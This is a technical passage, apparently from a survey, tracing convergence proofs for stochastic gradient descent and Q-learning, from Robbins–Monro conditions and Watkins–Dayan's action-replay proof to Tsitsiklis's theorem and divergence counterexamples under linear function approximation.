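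Stochastic gradient descent does less well on non-convex objectives. If the objective is smooth, it needs on the order of (1/ε)^(2p/(p−1)) samples to make the gradient norm about ε in the p-th-moment sense. Methods that clip gradients (shorten any that exceed a threshold) or normalise them to a fixed length need (1/ε)^(2+p/(p−1)). Both exponents are 4 at p = 2, but at p = 1.5 they are 6 and 5, so halving ε requires 64 times as many samples without clipping and 32 times as many with it. Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that no fixed schedule of non-increasing step sizes removes this difference. At p = 1.5, reducing the probability of failure from 10% to 1% also multiplies their lower bound on the samples stochastic gradient descent needs by 100, whereas the requirement for normalised methods grows only by logarithmic factors.

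Yamada, Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise*, keep the usual descent argument but change the assumption on J. The last term of the descent lemma contains the squared step, whose average is infinite when the noise has infinite variance. They instead assume that the gradient changes by at most L‖x − y‖^ν between x and y, for some ν ≤ 1, which replaces the square with the power ν + 1. That term has a finite average if ν + 1 ≤ p. They use this to prove that stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which moves along a running average of past gradients, converges without clipping or normalisation.

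This assumption excludes many ordinary problems. For ν below 1, a strongly convex function can satisfy it only on a region of diameter at most (L/σ)^(1/(1−ν)), so never on the whole space. For example, J = ½x² fails it on the whole line. Yamada and colleagues conclude that ordinary smoothness is poorly suited to heavy-tailed noise. But in the September 2026 version of their paper, Fatkhullin and colleagues prove convergence for smooth non-convex objectives by bounding E‖∇J‖ᵖ, which suggests that the difficulty comes from measuring squared gradients. Their result covers the plain algorithm without momentum.

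### The differential-equation method

The proofs so far start from a quantity that decreases on average, and each new algorithm needs its own such quantity. The differential-equation method instead uses the smooth path the algorithm would follow if its steps were tiny and its noise averaged out. Benaim, who later extended the method, credits it to Lennart Ljung (1977) and to Harold Kushner and Dean Clark (1978).

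In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), the control engineer Ljung recalls simulating self-learning classifiers in 1970 and finding that they sometimes converged and sometimes diverged, for no clear reason. Whether they converged turned out to depend on how a certain function changes sign around the expected convergence point. In one dimension, Robbins and Monro's assumption that M is below c to the left of θ and above c to the right is a similar condition, because it makes the average update point towards θ from both sides. Ljung's *Strong Convergence of a Stochastic Approximation Algorithm* (1978) strengthened earlier almost-sure results for the Robbins–Monro and Kiefer–Wolfowitz procedures, using an approach that extends directly to more complex algorithms.

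For the recursion x ← x + α(F(x, Y) − x), the associated equation is

dx/dt = F̄(x) − x.

Without noise, the recursion is Euler's method for solving this equation numerically, with αₖ as the time increment. So k steps cover a time tₖ, the sum of the first k step sizes. The proof takes windows of fixed length in this time and compares the iterates in each window with the exact solution, or flow, that starts from the same point.

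Within a window, the iterates differ from the ODE solution because of two errors. One comes from taking finite steps, and it shrinks as the steps do. The other is the accumulated noise, Σ αₖ(F(xₖ, Yₖ) − F̄(xₖ)), whose variance is at most a constant times Σ αₖ² over the window. With αₖ = 1/k, a window of length 1 that starts at step 1,000 runs to about step 2,718. If the noise at each step has variance 1, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 0.025. For a window that starts at step 1,000,000, the standard deviation is about 0.0008, because later windows contain more steps and the noise averages out more completely.

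Suppose that the flow converges to x⋆ from every starting point and stays close to x⋆ if it starts close to it. Over a long enough window the flow comes near x⋆, and so do the iterates, because they follow the flow with an error that tends to zero. Repeating the argument over later windows, where the errors are smaller, gives almost-sure convergence. Of the two Robbins–Monro conditions, the infinite sum of steps makes tₖ grow without limit, so the flow has enough time to come near x⋆, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise in late windows negligible.

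For stochastic gradient descent the equation is, up to a constant factor in time, dx/dt = −∇J(x), along which J falls at the rate ‖∇J‖². The method also works without an objective. For example, the average update (−x₁ + 5x₂, −5x₁ − x₂) is not the gradient of any function, because its cross-derivatives, 5 and −5, differ. The flow still spirals into the origin, and its distance from the origin shrinks like e^(−t). With a fixed step of 0.1, each update would multiply that distance by √(0.9² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.03, so the iterates would move outwards, but the method shows that they converge with decreasing steps. This matters for Q-learning, whose average update is not the gradient of an objective either.

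The method gives no convergence rate because the comparison with the flow is only accurate in the limit. Chen and Maguluri get a rate by applying a Lyapunov function to the recursion instead of the flow.

The argument also assumes that the iterates stay bounded, because the errors within a window can grow with the size of x. Every solution of dx/dt = −x³ tends to 0, but the corresponding recursion, xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − αₖxₖ³ with steps 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, can diverge even without noise. Starting from 2, it goes to −6, 102 and −353,634, overshooting 0 and landing further away each time. Boundedness therefore needs a separate proof, for example from a quantity such as ‖x − x⋆‖² that satisfies the Robbins–Siegmund inequality, or from Vivek Borkar and Sean Meyn's later test, which is based on the average update far from the origin.

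## 1989 to 1994: Q-learning is proved to converge

In 1987, while working at Philips Research Laboratories in England, Christopher Watkins read a 1983 paper by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson on an algorithm that learned to balance a pole. In his short memoir *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls searching for a framework that would explain why the algorithm worked, and finding it in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. In the textbook, the whole decision process was known. Watkins wanted an agent inside an unknown process to do the same computation one experience at a time, and one-step Q-learning was the simplest method he found.

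Watkins's thesis of May 1989 sketched a proof that Q-learning converges. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, pointed out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, and he and Watkins published a corrected proof in 1992.

### The action-replay proof

In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) prove that a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair converges to Q⋆ with probability 1. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and step sizes of at least 0 and below 1. The step sizes used on visits to any one pair must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. The experiences need not form a trajectory, so the next state in one experience can differ from the starting state of the following one.

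Watkins and Dayan prove convergence by constructing an artificial decision process, the action-replay process, whose optimal action values are exactly the entries of the current Q-table. They then show that this process approaches the real one, so the proof does not track the error from step to step.

Watkins and Dayan describe the action-replay process as a card game. Each experience goes on a card that records the state, action, reward, next state and step size. The cards are stacked with the newest on top, and the bottom card holds the initial Q-values. A player in state s who chooses action a goes down the deck to the first card for that pair and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward and moves to the recorded next state, keeping only the cards below this one. On tails, the player discards the card and continues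 down to the next card for the same pair. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial value for the chosen pair, and the game ends.

Three experiences from the three-entry example, with a table of zeros and a step size of ½, give the following deck:

| Card | State and action | Reward | Next state | Entry after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 2 | B | ½ × 2 = 1 |
| 2 | A, try | 0 | B | ½ × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 |
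| 3 | A, try | 0 | A | ½ × 0.45 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.4275 |

Suppose a player in A holds all three cards and chooses "try". Heads on card 3 leaves the player in A with two cards, where the best action is "try" again, worth 0.45 before discounting. Tails leads directly to card 2, where "try" is also worth 0.45, undiscounted. The value of the game is ½ × 0.9 × 0.45 + ½ × 0.45 = 0.4275, the same as the table entry. The two match in general because adding a card with step size α changes the game's value in the same way as the Q-learning update. The old value stays in place with probability 1 − α, and with probability α it is replaced by the reward plus γ times the best value in the next state.

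The remaining task is to show that a game with a tall deck resembles the real process. In the game, "try" leads the player to B with some probability. Each new experience of "try" moves this probability a fraction α of the way towards 1 if the outcome was B, and towards 0 otherwise. The probability is therefore a Robbins–Monro average of zeros and ones, and it converges to the true value, ½.

The player moves down the deck during the game, however, and the lower part contains too few cards for accurate averages. Discounting limits the resulting error. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, everything after the first k moves is worth at most γᵏR/(1 − γ), which can be made as small as desired by choosing k large enough. A player who starts high enough will almost certainly stay above any given level for k moves, because the probability of passing every card for a pair between two levels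 is the product of the factors 1 − α. This product tends to zero as the upper level rises, since the step sizes have an infinite sum. The first k moves therefore have nearly the true probabilities and rewards, so the table entries are close to Q⋆.

Tsitsiklis objected that this proof implicitly treats the step sizes for each pair as fixed in advance, which rules out exploration guided by experience. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) uses the same construction and allows any rule for choosing actions. Both papers quote an averaging theorem for bounded samples with a common mean, but the argument needs the mean given the past to be constant. If a single coin toss determined every sample, for example, each would have mean ½, but their average would be 0 or 1. The next states meet the stronger condition because P(s′ | s, a) does not depend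 on earlier events, so the proof also works when experience guides exploration.

Watkins and Dayan sketched extensions to updates that change several entries at once and to undiscounted problems in which every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state. They did not cover updates that use rewards from several successive steps, or values stored in any form other than a table. Watkins's thesis had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table. The construction in their proof is specific to Q-learning, so it does not help with other algorithms.

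### Why the proof for gradient descent does not carry over

The obvious alternative was to reuse the proof for stochastic gradient descent. That proof relies on an average update that follows a gradient and on a squared distance to the solution that falls on average. Neither holds for Q-learning. Let e_w, e_t and e_B be the errors in the entries for "wait", "try" and B in the three-entry example. Near the optimum, where "try" is the better action in A, the average synchronous update is α times

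(0.9e_t − e_w, 0.45e_B − 0.55e_t, −0.1e_B).

As with "wait" and "try" earlier, the slopes do not match. "Try" depends on B with slope 0.45, but B does not depend on "try", so the update has no objective to decrease.

The squared Euclidean distance can also grow. Take the errors (0.45, 1, 2.25), for which "try" is still the better action. The average update is α times (0.45, 0.4625, −0.225), and its inner product with the error is

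0.2025 + 0.4625 − 0.5063 ≈ +0.159.

Because this is positive, the update increases the squared distance for every α above zero, whereas the earlier example of Euclidean growth used a full application of H. The large error in B spreads to "try", and the error in "try" spreads to "wait", faster than B's own error shrinks. The largest error, B's, still falls from 2.25 to 2.25 − 0.225α.

Counting B's squared error twice would restore the decrease near this optimum. But suitable weights depend on the unknown transition probabilities and on which actions look best, and the best-looking actions can change as the table does.

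The max-norm distance itself fails as a Lyapunov function for a different reason. Suppose two entries have the same positive error, and independent noise of +1 or −1 affects each. In three of the four equally likely cases at least one entry moves up by α, and in the fourth both move down by α. The noise therefore raises the largest error by α/2 on average, whereas the noise would add only a multiple of α² to a squared Euclidean distance. The Robbins–Siegmund theorem needs the added noise terms to have a finite sum, but Σ α is infinite.

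### Separating the noise from the contraction

The proofs of 1993 and 1994 average the noise in each entry separately before they use the max norm. Jaakkola and colleagues put the argument into a general lemma about an error Δ with finitely many entries, each updated by

Δ(x) ← (1 − α(x))Δ(x) + b(x)F(x).

The lemma measures distance in a weighted max norm, which divides each entry by a fixed positive weight before taking the largest. It concludes that Δ tends to zero almost surely if the following conditions hold:

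- For every entry, the weights α and b both have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, and given the past b is on average no larger than α.
- The mean of F given the past has norm at most γ‖Δ‖, for some γ below 1.
- The variance of F given the past is at most C(1 + ‖Δ‖)², for some constant C.

For Q-learning, Δ = Q − Q⋆, b = α and F is the sampled target minus Q⋆(s, a). The mean of F is (HQ)(s, a) − (HQ⋆)(s, a), so the middle condition holds because H is a contraction. The variance condition holds because the target grows at most linearly with the table's entries.

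To prove the lemma, Jaakkola and colleagues split the error into Δ = δ + w. The updates to δ use the mean of F, and the updates to w use the rest, which is martingale-difference noise. If Δ stays bounded, the noise has bounded variance, and Dvoretzky's theorem shows that every entry of w tends to zero. Once ‖w‖ is below a small number ε, the updates to δ pull its entries towards values of size at most γ(‖δ‖ + ε). This is a contraction whenever ‖δ‖ is larger than a fixed multiple of ε, so ‖δ‖ eventually shrinks to within that multiple. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, δ tends to zero, and so does Δ.

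They remove the boundedness assumption with a scaling argument, which applies when multiplying the current error by a constant multiplies all later errors by the same constant. If the error is shrunk back to a fixed size C whenever it exceeds C, the resulting bounded process tends to zero, so it needs only finitely many corrections. The original process differs from it by a finite factor, so it also tends to zero. The noise does not scale in this way, because its size can be proportional to 1 + ‖Δ‖. They therefore split it again, into a part with bounded variance, which averages out, and a part that does scale.

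The separate weights α and b are unnecessary for Q-learning but useful for TD(λ), which Sutton introduced in 1988 to predict the value of a fixed policy. TD(λ) averages predictions that use one, two, three or more observed rewards before relying on the table, with weights that decline geometrically in λ. The lemma covers TD(λ) both when updates wait until the end of a sequence and when they happen at every step, and nobody had previously proved the second case. The conference version, *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, also requires in the second case that the step sizes within a sequence become nearly equal. These results cover multi-step updates for prediction, but not for Q-learning, where the policy is also changing.

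### Tsitsiklis's theorem

Tsitsiklis worked on the same problem independently and proved a result for a more general algorithm. Its update to entry i is

xᵢ ← xᵢ + αᵢ(F̄ᵢ(x̃) − xᵢ + wᵢ),

where wᵢ is noise and x̃ is a copy of the table in which some entries may be out of date. This describes several processors that update different entries in parallel and do not always have one another's latest values. The convergence theorem for contractions assumes that:

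- Every outdated value is eventually discarded, so the time from which each entry of x̃ comes tends to infinity.
- The algorithm chooses the entries to update, the step sizes and the outdated values before the new noise appears. It may use the whole history to do so.
- The noise has mean zero given the history, and its variance is at most A + Bm², where A and B are constants and m is the largest absolute entry that the table has had so far.
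- Each step size is between 0 and 1. For every entry, the step sizes have an infinite sum, and the sum of their squares is at most a fixed constant.
- There are a point x⋆ and a factor κ < 1 such that ‖F̄(x) − x⋆‖ ≤ κ‖x − x⋆‖ for all x, in a weighted max norm.

The last condition is weaker than contraction because it compares each point only with x⋆. The variance in Q-learning must be allowed to grow with m² because the sampled target contains the table's own entries. For example, if the next state could be worth either m or −m, the target's standard deviation would be of order γm.

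The proof first shows that the table cannot grow without limit. This is easy when rewards are bounded. In the three-entry example, a table that starts between 0 and 20 stays there, because every target is at most 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. But Tsitsiklis assumes only that rewards have finite variance, so a run of extreme rewards could push entries to any size, and larger entries could produce larger noise.

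The argument uses the fact that H shrinks very large tables. In the example, no entry of HQ is larger in absolute value than 0.9‖Q‖∞ + 2. If G is at least 40 and no entry has ever exceeded G/0.95 in absolute value, then the average target is at most 0.9G/0.95 + 2 in absolute value, which is below G. The argument takes G from a sequence of levels, starting at 40 or higher, each 1/0.95 times the one before. Whenever the absolute value of an entry exceeds the next level, G is raised to the first level above it.

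The noise w divided by G has bounded variance. Let W be the scaled noise accumulated in one entry, updated by W ← (1 − α)W + αw/G. This update is stochastic gradient descent on ½W², so W tends to zero almost surely. The scaled noise accumulated from any sufficiently late time onwards therefore also stays small, since its size is at most the sum of the sizes of W at the start and end of the period.

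Suppose the table grew without limit. Then G would rise infinitely often, including at some time late enough that the accumulated noise stays below 5% of G afterward. From then on, each update mixes an entry of size at most G, plus accumulated noise, with an average target of size at most G. No entry can exceed G/0.95, so G never rises again, which contradicts the assumption.

**Shrinking boxes.** The second stage traps the table in a sequence of ever smaller boxes around x⋆. Suppose that, from some time on, every error is at most D. With κ = 0.9, we wait until the noise that accumulates from then on stays below 0.018D in every entry, and until all outdated values also come from inside the box. Let Y start at D and follow the noiseless recursion

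Y ← (1 − α)Y + α × 0.9D.

By induction, the error in each entry is at most Y plus the accumulated noise, because the average target is never more than 0.9D from the solution. Because the step sizes sum to infinity, Y tends to 0.9D and eventually falls below 0.918D. From then on, every error is at most 0.936D, and the argument repeats with this smaller bound.

An initial error of 20 takes 81 such boxes to fall below 0.1, compared with 51 exact applications of H. The difference comes from the allowance for noise, and a smaller allowance would need fewer boxes but longer waits. The proof gives no convergence rate because both waiting times depend on the random path and it does not bound them.

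Tsitsiklis's theorem still applies when a learner keeps changing how it explores, because the theorem does not require the long-run update frequencies that the differential-equation method uses to define an average flow.

### Updating every pair infinitely often

All of these theorems require the step sizes for each state-action pair to have an infinite sum. Regehr and Ayoub note that, since no step size exceeds 1, every pair must be visited infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledged that this is a strong condition, but argued that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under a weaker one.

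Always choosing the action that currently looks best can violate the condition. In the three-entry example, suppose a learner starts in A with a table of zeros and chooses "wait" first. The reward makes the entry for "wait" positive while the entry for "try" stays at zero, so the learner waits forever. The entry for "wait" tends to 10, while the optimal value of A is 16.36. A common remedy is ε-greedy exploration, which chooses a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action that currently looks best. It tries every action infinitely often in every state that the learner visits infinitely often.

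With infinitely many states, exploration may not be enough, because the process can drift away and never come back. *On the instability of local learning algorithms* (2025) simulates ε-greedy Q-learning on a load-balancing problem with an infinite state space and γ = 0.1. The state kept growing with a constant step size of 0.2, and the curves for step sizes of 1/(n + 1) looked the same. A process that drifts away visits each state only finitely often, so decreasing step sizes cannot meet the convergence condition either.

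### Per-pair and global step sizes

A learner can shrink its step sizes in two ways. It can count the visits to each state-action pair and use, for example, 1/n on the n-th visit to that pair. Or it can use a single global schedule, such as 1/t at time t, whichever pair it updates. Textbook writers and practitioners usually prefer a global schedule, which needs no per-pair counters.

Tsitsiklis's conditions allow step sizes based on either the number of visits to each state-action pair or the global time, but a global schedule requires more frequent visits. Suppose a learner tries some action with probability 1/t at time t, independently of everything else. The expected number of tries is Σ 1/t, which is infinite, so with probability 1 the learner tries the action infinitely often. If the step size is 1/n on the nth try, the step sizes on those tries have an infinite sum. If it is 1/t at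 time t, their expected sum is Σ 1/t², which is finite, so the action's Q-value permanently retains part of its initial error. Both schedules meet the conditions if the learner visits every pair with a positive long-run frequency.

The schedules also change the average dynamics. Per-pair steps move all entries towards their targets at comparable rates, while global steps move each entry at a rate proportional to how often its pair occurs. These unequal rates do not prevent convergence in discounted problems, because the largest error still shrinks at a positive rate. Antrobius and Zhang (2026), in *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks*, know of no discounted algorithm that converges with per-pair steps but diverges with global ones.

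They show that the two can differ when the aim is to maximise the average reward per step, with no discounting. Their example is differential temporal-difference learning, which evaluates a fixed policy. It keeps an estimate J of the average reward and a table v of relative state values. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it computes

δ = r − J + v(s′) − v(s),

and adds αδ to v(s) and αηδ to J, where η is a positive constant. (If another policy collects the data, both changes also include a factor that corrects for the difference between the policies.) J therefore changes by η times the total change in the table, so an error in any one state affects the update of every other state. This coupling breaks the max-norm argument.

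With per-pair steps, Yi Wan and colleagues proved in 2021 that the algorithm converges for every η > 0. Antrobius and Zhang constructed a 25-state process in which the learner spends about 96% of its time in one state and visits each of the others once every 550 steps on average. With global steps, the associated differential equation is stable if η is below 1/550 or above 3/550, and unstable in between. When they simulated the algorithm with global steps, η = 2/550 and all rewards equal to zero, the table diverged in growing oscillations, and other random seeds gave the same result. They proved that the differential equation is unstable, but whether the algorithm diverges almost surely is still open. Such processes seem to be rare, since a random search did not find one and they had to build theirs by hand.

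Average-reward Q-learning has a similar problem. *Non-Asymptotic Guarantees for Average-Reward Q-Learning with Adaptive Stepsizes* (Chen, 2025) proves that the algorithm converges with a separate step size for each state-action pair and shows that it does not reach the correct target without them.

### Undiscounted problems

Tsitsiklis also considered problems in which costs add up without discounting until the process reaches a cost-free final state. With γ = 1, H need not contract in the max norm, because adding 1 to every entry outside the final state also adds 1 to the updated value of any action that cannot reach the final state in one step.

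If every policy eventually reaches the final state, H is still a contraction in a weighted max norm, and the theorem above applies. Shortest-path problems generally violate this condition, because a policy can cycle forever. Tsitsiklis allows policies that may never reach the final state, provided that each has infinite expected cost from at least one starting state and that at least one policy always reaches the final state. H may then not be a contraction in any norm, but it is monotone, meaning that raising entries of the table never lowers an updated value.

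Monotonicity is enough to construct another sequence of boxes. The first box has upper corner U = x⋆ + r and lower corner L = x⋆ − r, where the number r is added to or subtracted from every entry and is large enough for the box to contain the table. Each stage replaces U with the average of U and H(U), which lowers U toward x⋆, and L rises to x⋆ in the same way. As before, the averaged noise dies out and the table enters each smaller box in turn.

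This proof works only if the table stays bounded. Tsitsiklis showed that it does when costs and initial entries are non-negative, or when the algorithm projects large tables back into a fixed region, but left the general case open. Yu and Bertsekas (2013), in *On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, proved that the table stays bounded without either condition, which completed the convergence proof for stochastic shortest path problems.

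### The same argument in 2026

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, use the shrinking boxes for another undiscounted problem: maximising the probability of reaching a target state. Their algorithm fixes the value of every target at 1 and of every other final state at 0, and updates the remaining entries by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)).

They assume that the agent cannot stay among the non-final states forever. Without this assumption, the Bellman equation can have more than one solution. Suppose that "try" leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability, and "wait" changes nothing. The true value of both actions is 0.5. But a table with 0.8 for "wait" and 0.5 for "try" also satisfies the equation, because "wait" is worth the larger of the two entries.

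Under their assumption, let T(s) be the longest expected time to finish from state s under any policy. Each action takes one step, so the expected value of T at the next state is at most T(s) − 1. If the error in each state s is at most cT(s) for some constant c, one application of the Bellman operator reduces this bound to c(T(s) − 1), which is at most (1 − 1/T_max)cT(s), where T_max is the largest T(s). The operator therefore multiplies the distance to the solution by at most 1 − 1/T_max in the max norm weighted by T. T_max acts as the effective horizon, and Q-learning does not need its value.

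The rest of the proof follows Tsitsiklis. All entries stay between 0 and 1, so the boundedness stage is unnecessary. With ε-greedy exploration and per-pair step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, the table converges almost surely. Since there are finitely many actions, the greedy policy is exactly optimal from some time on.

Chang and Bansal ran the algorithm on nine standard verification benchmarks, and the results show that almost-sure convergence can mean little in practice. With steps of 1/n, the ordinary version reduced the error at the initial state to below 0.01 and kept it there on only five of the nine. On a benchmark whose target is at least 76 steps away, the error was still 1.0 after 280 million samples, even though every episode reached the target. Each entry averaged in all its earlier, outdated update targets, so the target's value spread back to earlier states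 very slowly.

A second version stores each episode and applies the updates in reverse order, so a single pass can carry the target's value back to the start. It got below 0.01 on all nine benchmarks and needed 215 samples on the one with the distant target. That benchmark favours the method because its optimal value is 1 and the first update to an entry, with step size 1, copies the value of the next state.

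Reversing the order also breaks a step in the proof. By the time the algorithm replays a transition, later transitions have already changed the table, and those depended on its outcome, so the noise may no longer have mean zero given the past. Chang and Bansal compare each target with the table as it stood at the start of the episode, for which the noise does have mean zero. The difference is at most the sum of the step sizes in the episode. This sum tends to zero because episodes have a maximum length, so the boxes still shrink to the solution.

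## 1995 to 2009: function approximation breaks the contraction

The proofs of 1992 to 1994 assume that every state-action pair has its own entry and that each entry is updated infinitely many times. Few large problems allow this. A Tetris board has 200 squares, each full or empty, and there are seven kinds of falling piece, which gives up to 7 × 2²⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁶¹. A learner will never see most of them and has to estimate their values from the states it has seen. Function approximation does this by computing all the values from a much smaller set of adjustable parameters. In the mid-1990s researchers found that Q-learning's update can then diverge, even in a process with two states whose exact values the parameters can represent.

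### Linear features and the semi-gradient

Linear function approximation describes each state-action pair by a list of numbers φ(s, a), its features, and estimates the pair's value as a weighted sum of them:

Q_w(s, a) = φ(s, a)·w.

Here w is the vector of weights to be learned (the letter no longer stands for noise). In Tetris, the features might be the height of the wall and the number of holes in it. A table is the special case in which every pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others.

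After a transition from (s, a) to s′ with reward r, Q-learning with linear features updates all the weights at once:

w ← w + αδφ(s, a), where δ = r + γ max_b Q_w(s′, b) − Q_w(s, a).

This is called a semi-gradient update because it differentiates only the prediction Q_w(s, a) and treats the target, r + γ max_b Q_w(s′, b), as a constant. A full stochastic gradient step on the squared error ½δ² would also differentiate the target, which depends on w too.

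### A projection after every update

Suppose that a fraction d(s, a) of the updates goes to each pair. If the targets really were constant, the updates would be ordinary gradient descent, and they would converge to the representable table closest to the targets, measured by

‖Q‖_d = √(Σ d(s, a)Q(s, a)²).

The map from any table to its closest representable table is a projection, written Π. Since the average target is HQ_w, where H is the Bellman optimality operator, each update is a small step towards ΠHQ_w. If the features are linearly independent, the average update is zero exactly when

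Q_w = ΠHQ_w,

which is the projected Bellman equation. H shrinks max-norm distances by the factor γ, but Π shortens lengths only in the weighted norm above and can increase the max norm. The combination ΠH therefore need not be a contraction.

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives an example in which function approximation breaks the contraction. It has two states and no choice of actions. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. A single feature equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the estimates are w and 2w, and w = 0 gives the true values exactly.

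The target in both states is 2γw, which is γ times the estimate for state 2. With equal weight on the two states, the closest representable values to (1, 1) are (0.6, 1.2), so the projection can increase the max norm by 20%. If each iteration solves the least-squares fit to the targets exactly, as in the version that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed, w becomes 6γw/5, so any nonzero w grows in magnitude when γ exceeds 5/6.

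The semi-gradient update has the same threshold. An update from state 1 changes w by α(2γ − 1)w, and one from state 2 changes it by α × 2 × (2γw − 2w) = −4α(1 − γ)w. If the two states are equally likely, the average change is

½α(6γ − 5)w.

With γ = 0.9 and a fixed step size of 0.1, an update from state 1 multiplies w by 1.08 and one from state 2 multiplies it by 0.96. If the two updates are equally frequent, w grows tenfold about every 130 updates. With a decreasing step size of 1/k at update k, which satisfies the Robbins–Monro conditions, w still grows without limit, roughly like k^0.2.

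The result depends on how often the algorithm samples each state. A long trajectory stays in state 2, where every update shrinks w. If state 2 instead returned to state 1 with a small probability ε, the trajectory would keep visiting both states. The average change in w would then be proportional to −(4(1 − γ) + ε)w, so w would still shrink on average for every γ below 1. In the original process, w shrinks on average if less than a third of the samples come from state 1 at γ = 0.9, or less than about 4% at γ = 0.99.

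### Baird's counterexample

Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample has six states, all of which lead to state 6, and all rewards are again zero. The estimates use seven weights, w₀ to w₆. The estimate for state i is w₀ + 2wᵢ for states 1 to 5, and the estimate for state 6 is 2w₀ + w₆. The algorithm updates all six states equally often.

Suppose γ = 0.99, w₆ = 10 and the other weights are 1. The estimates are then 3 for states 1 to 5 and 12 for state 6, and the target is 11.88 everywhere. States 1 to 5 are each 8.88 below their target, so their updates increase the shared weight w₀. Only state 6's update decreases it, because its estimate is 0.12 too high. One small update from every state raises each of the first five estimates by about 80α. It raises their targets by about 87α, because the targets depend on the estimate for state 6, which contains w₀ twice, so the gap widens. On average the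 updates are unstable for every γ above 14/15, and the weights diverge.

The small steps fail to converge in this example because the states share a weight, so an update to one state moves the estimates of all the others, including the one that determines the targets. The shrinking-box proof needs each update to move one entry towards its own target and leave the rest unchanged, as happens in a table. The projection Π is not the cause, because seven weights can represent any six values and Π therefore changes nothing. Repeatedly fitting the targets exactly would be ordinary value iteration, which converges.

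Exact fitting can converge where semi-gradient steps diverge, and Lim and Lee (2025) give examples of the reverse in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation …*.

### Evaluating a policy from its own data

Richard Sutton pointed out in 1995 that in all the known counterexamples, the states to update were chosen independently of how the process moves. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the way these states are chosen matters. Their theorem covers TD(λ) for a fixed policy, with linear features and data from a single infinite trajectory of that policy. For λ = 0, the algorithm is the semi-gradient update without the maximum, applied to state values V_w(s) = φ(s)·w.

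The proof replaces the max norm by the norm ‖V‖_d, where d(s) is now the long-run fraction of time that the trajectory spends in state s. Let PV be the table that gives, for each state, the average of V over the next state. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

‖PV‖_d² ≤ Σ d(s) Σ P(s′ | s)V(s′)² = Σ d(s′)V(s′)² = ‖V‖_d².

The first equality holds because d is the long-run distribution, so if a state is drawn from d, the next state s′ also has distribution d. The Bellman operator of the policy, TV = r + γPV, therefore contracts in this norm by the factor γ. The first equality fails with any other weighting.

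The projection Π preserves this contraction because it maps each table to the closest representable one in the same norm. By Pythagoras's theorem, ‖V‖_d² = ‖ΠV‖_d² + ‖V − ΠV‖_d², so ΠV is never longer than V. Therefore ΠT also contracts by the factor γ, and the projected Bellman equation V = ΠTV has exactly one solution, V_w⋆.

The weights also move towards w⋆ on average. In a shorter paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give the calculation in a few lines. The inner product of w − w⋆ with the average update is α times

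⟨V_w − V_w⋆, ΠTV_w − V_w⟩_d ≤ γ‖V_w − V_w⋆‖_d² − ‖V_w − V_w⋆‖_d² = −(1 − γ)‖V_w − V_w⋆‖_d².

So the squared Euclidean distance between the weights and w⋆ can serve as the Lyapunov function, as in the proof for stochastic gradient descent, although the update does not follow a gradient. Because the noise is Markovian, they apply an existing theorem on stochastic approximation with such noise. The weights converge almost surely if the chain can reach every state from every other and has no fixed period, the features are linearly independent, and the step sizes are a non-increasing sequence, fixed in advance, that satisfies the Robbins–Monro conditions. The result extends to infinitely many states under further conditions on how fast the chain settles.

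The limit is usually not the closest representable table to the true values V. The theorem bounds its error by

‖V_w⋆ − V‖_d ≤ ((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)) ‖ΠV − V‖_d.

If the features can represent V exactly, the right-hand side is zero and the algorithm finds V. Otherwise, for λ = 0 and γ = 0.9, the error can be up to 10 times the smallest achievable error. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy credit V. Papavassiliou with a refinement that lowers this factor to 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 2.3. At γ = 0.99, the two factors are 100 and 7.1.

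The bound is weakest at λ = 0, where the algorithm bootstraps most, and at λ = 1 the limit is the best possible fit. Bertsekas's *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning* gives an example in which the approximation gets steadily worse as λ falls from 1 towards 0 and can become very poor. Values below 1 remain attractive because they often speed up learning in experiments.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved a converse. For any sampling distribution and any γ above 5/6, they reused the feature values 1 and 2 to construct a process and a single feature for which TD(0) diverges under that distribution.

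Nonlinear approximation can also cause divergence. In another of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's examples, the data come from the policy being evaluated, but a single parameter sets the position of the value vector on a curve that spirals outwards in a plane. The Bellman operator shrinks each point on the spiral towards the origin and also rotates it, so the nearest point of the spiral is further out than the starting point. The parameter and the values both diverge. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called this example somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could behave in the same way. Deep Q-networks raised the question again in 2013.

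### Why the argument fails for Q-learning

The argument fails for Q-learning at the step that uses the long-run distribution, because the behaviour policy determines the proportions of actions in the data, while the target uses the action that looks best. H can therefore increase distances in the weighted norm, although Π cannot. For example, if every pair receives the same share of the updates, this norm is a multiple of the Euclidean norm, in which H increased distances in the three-entry example.

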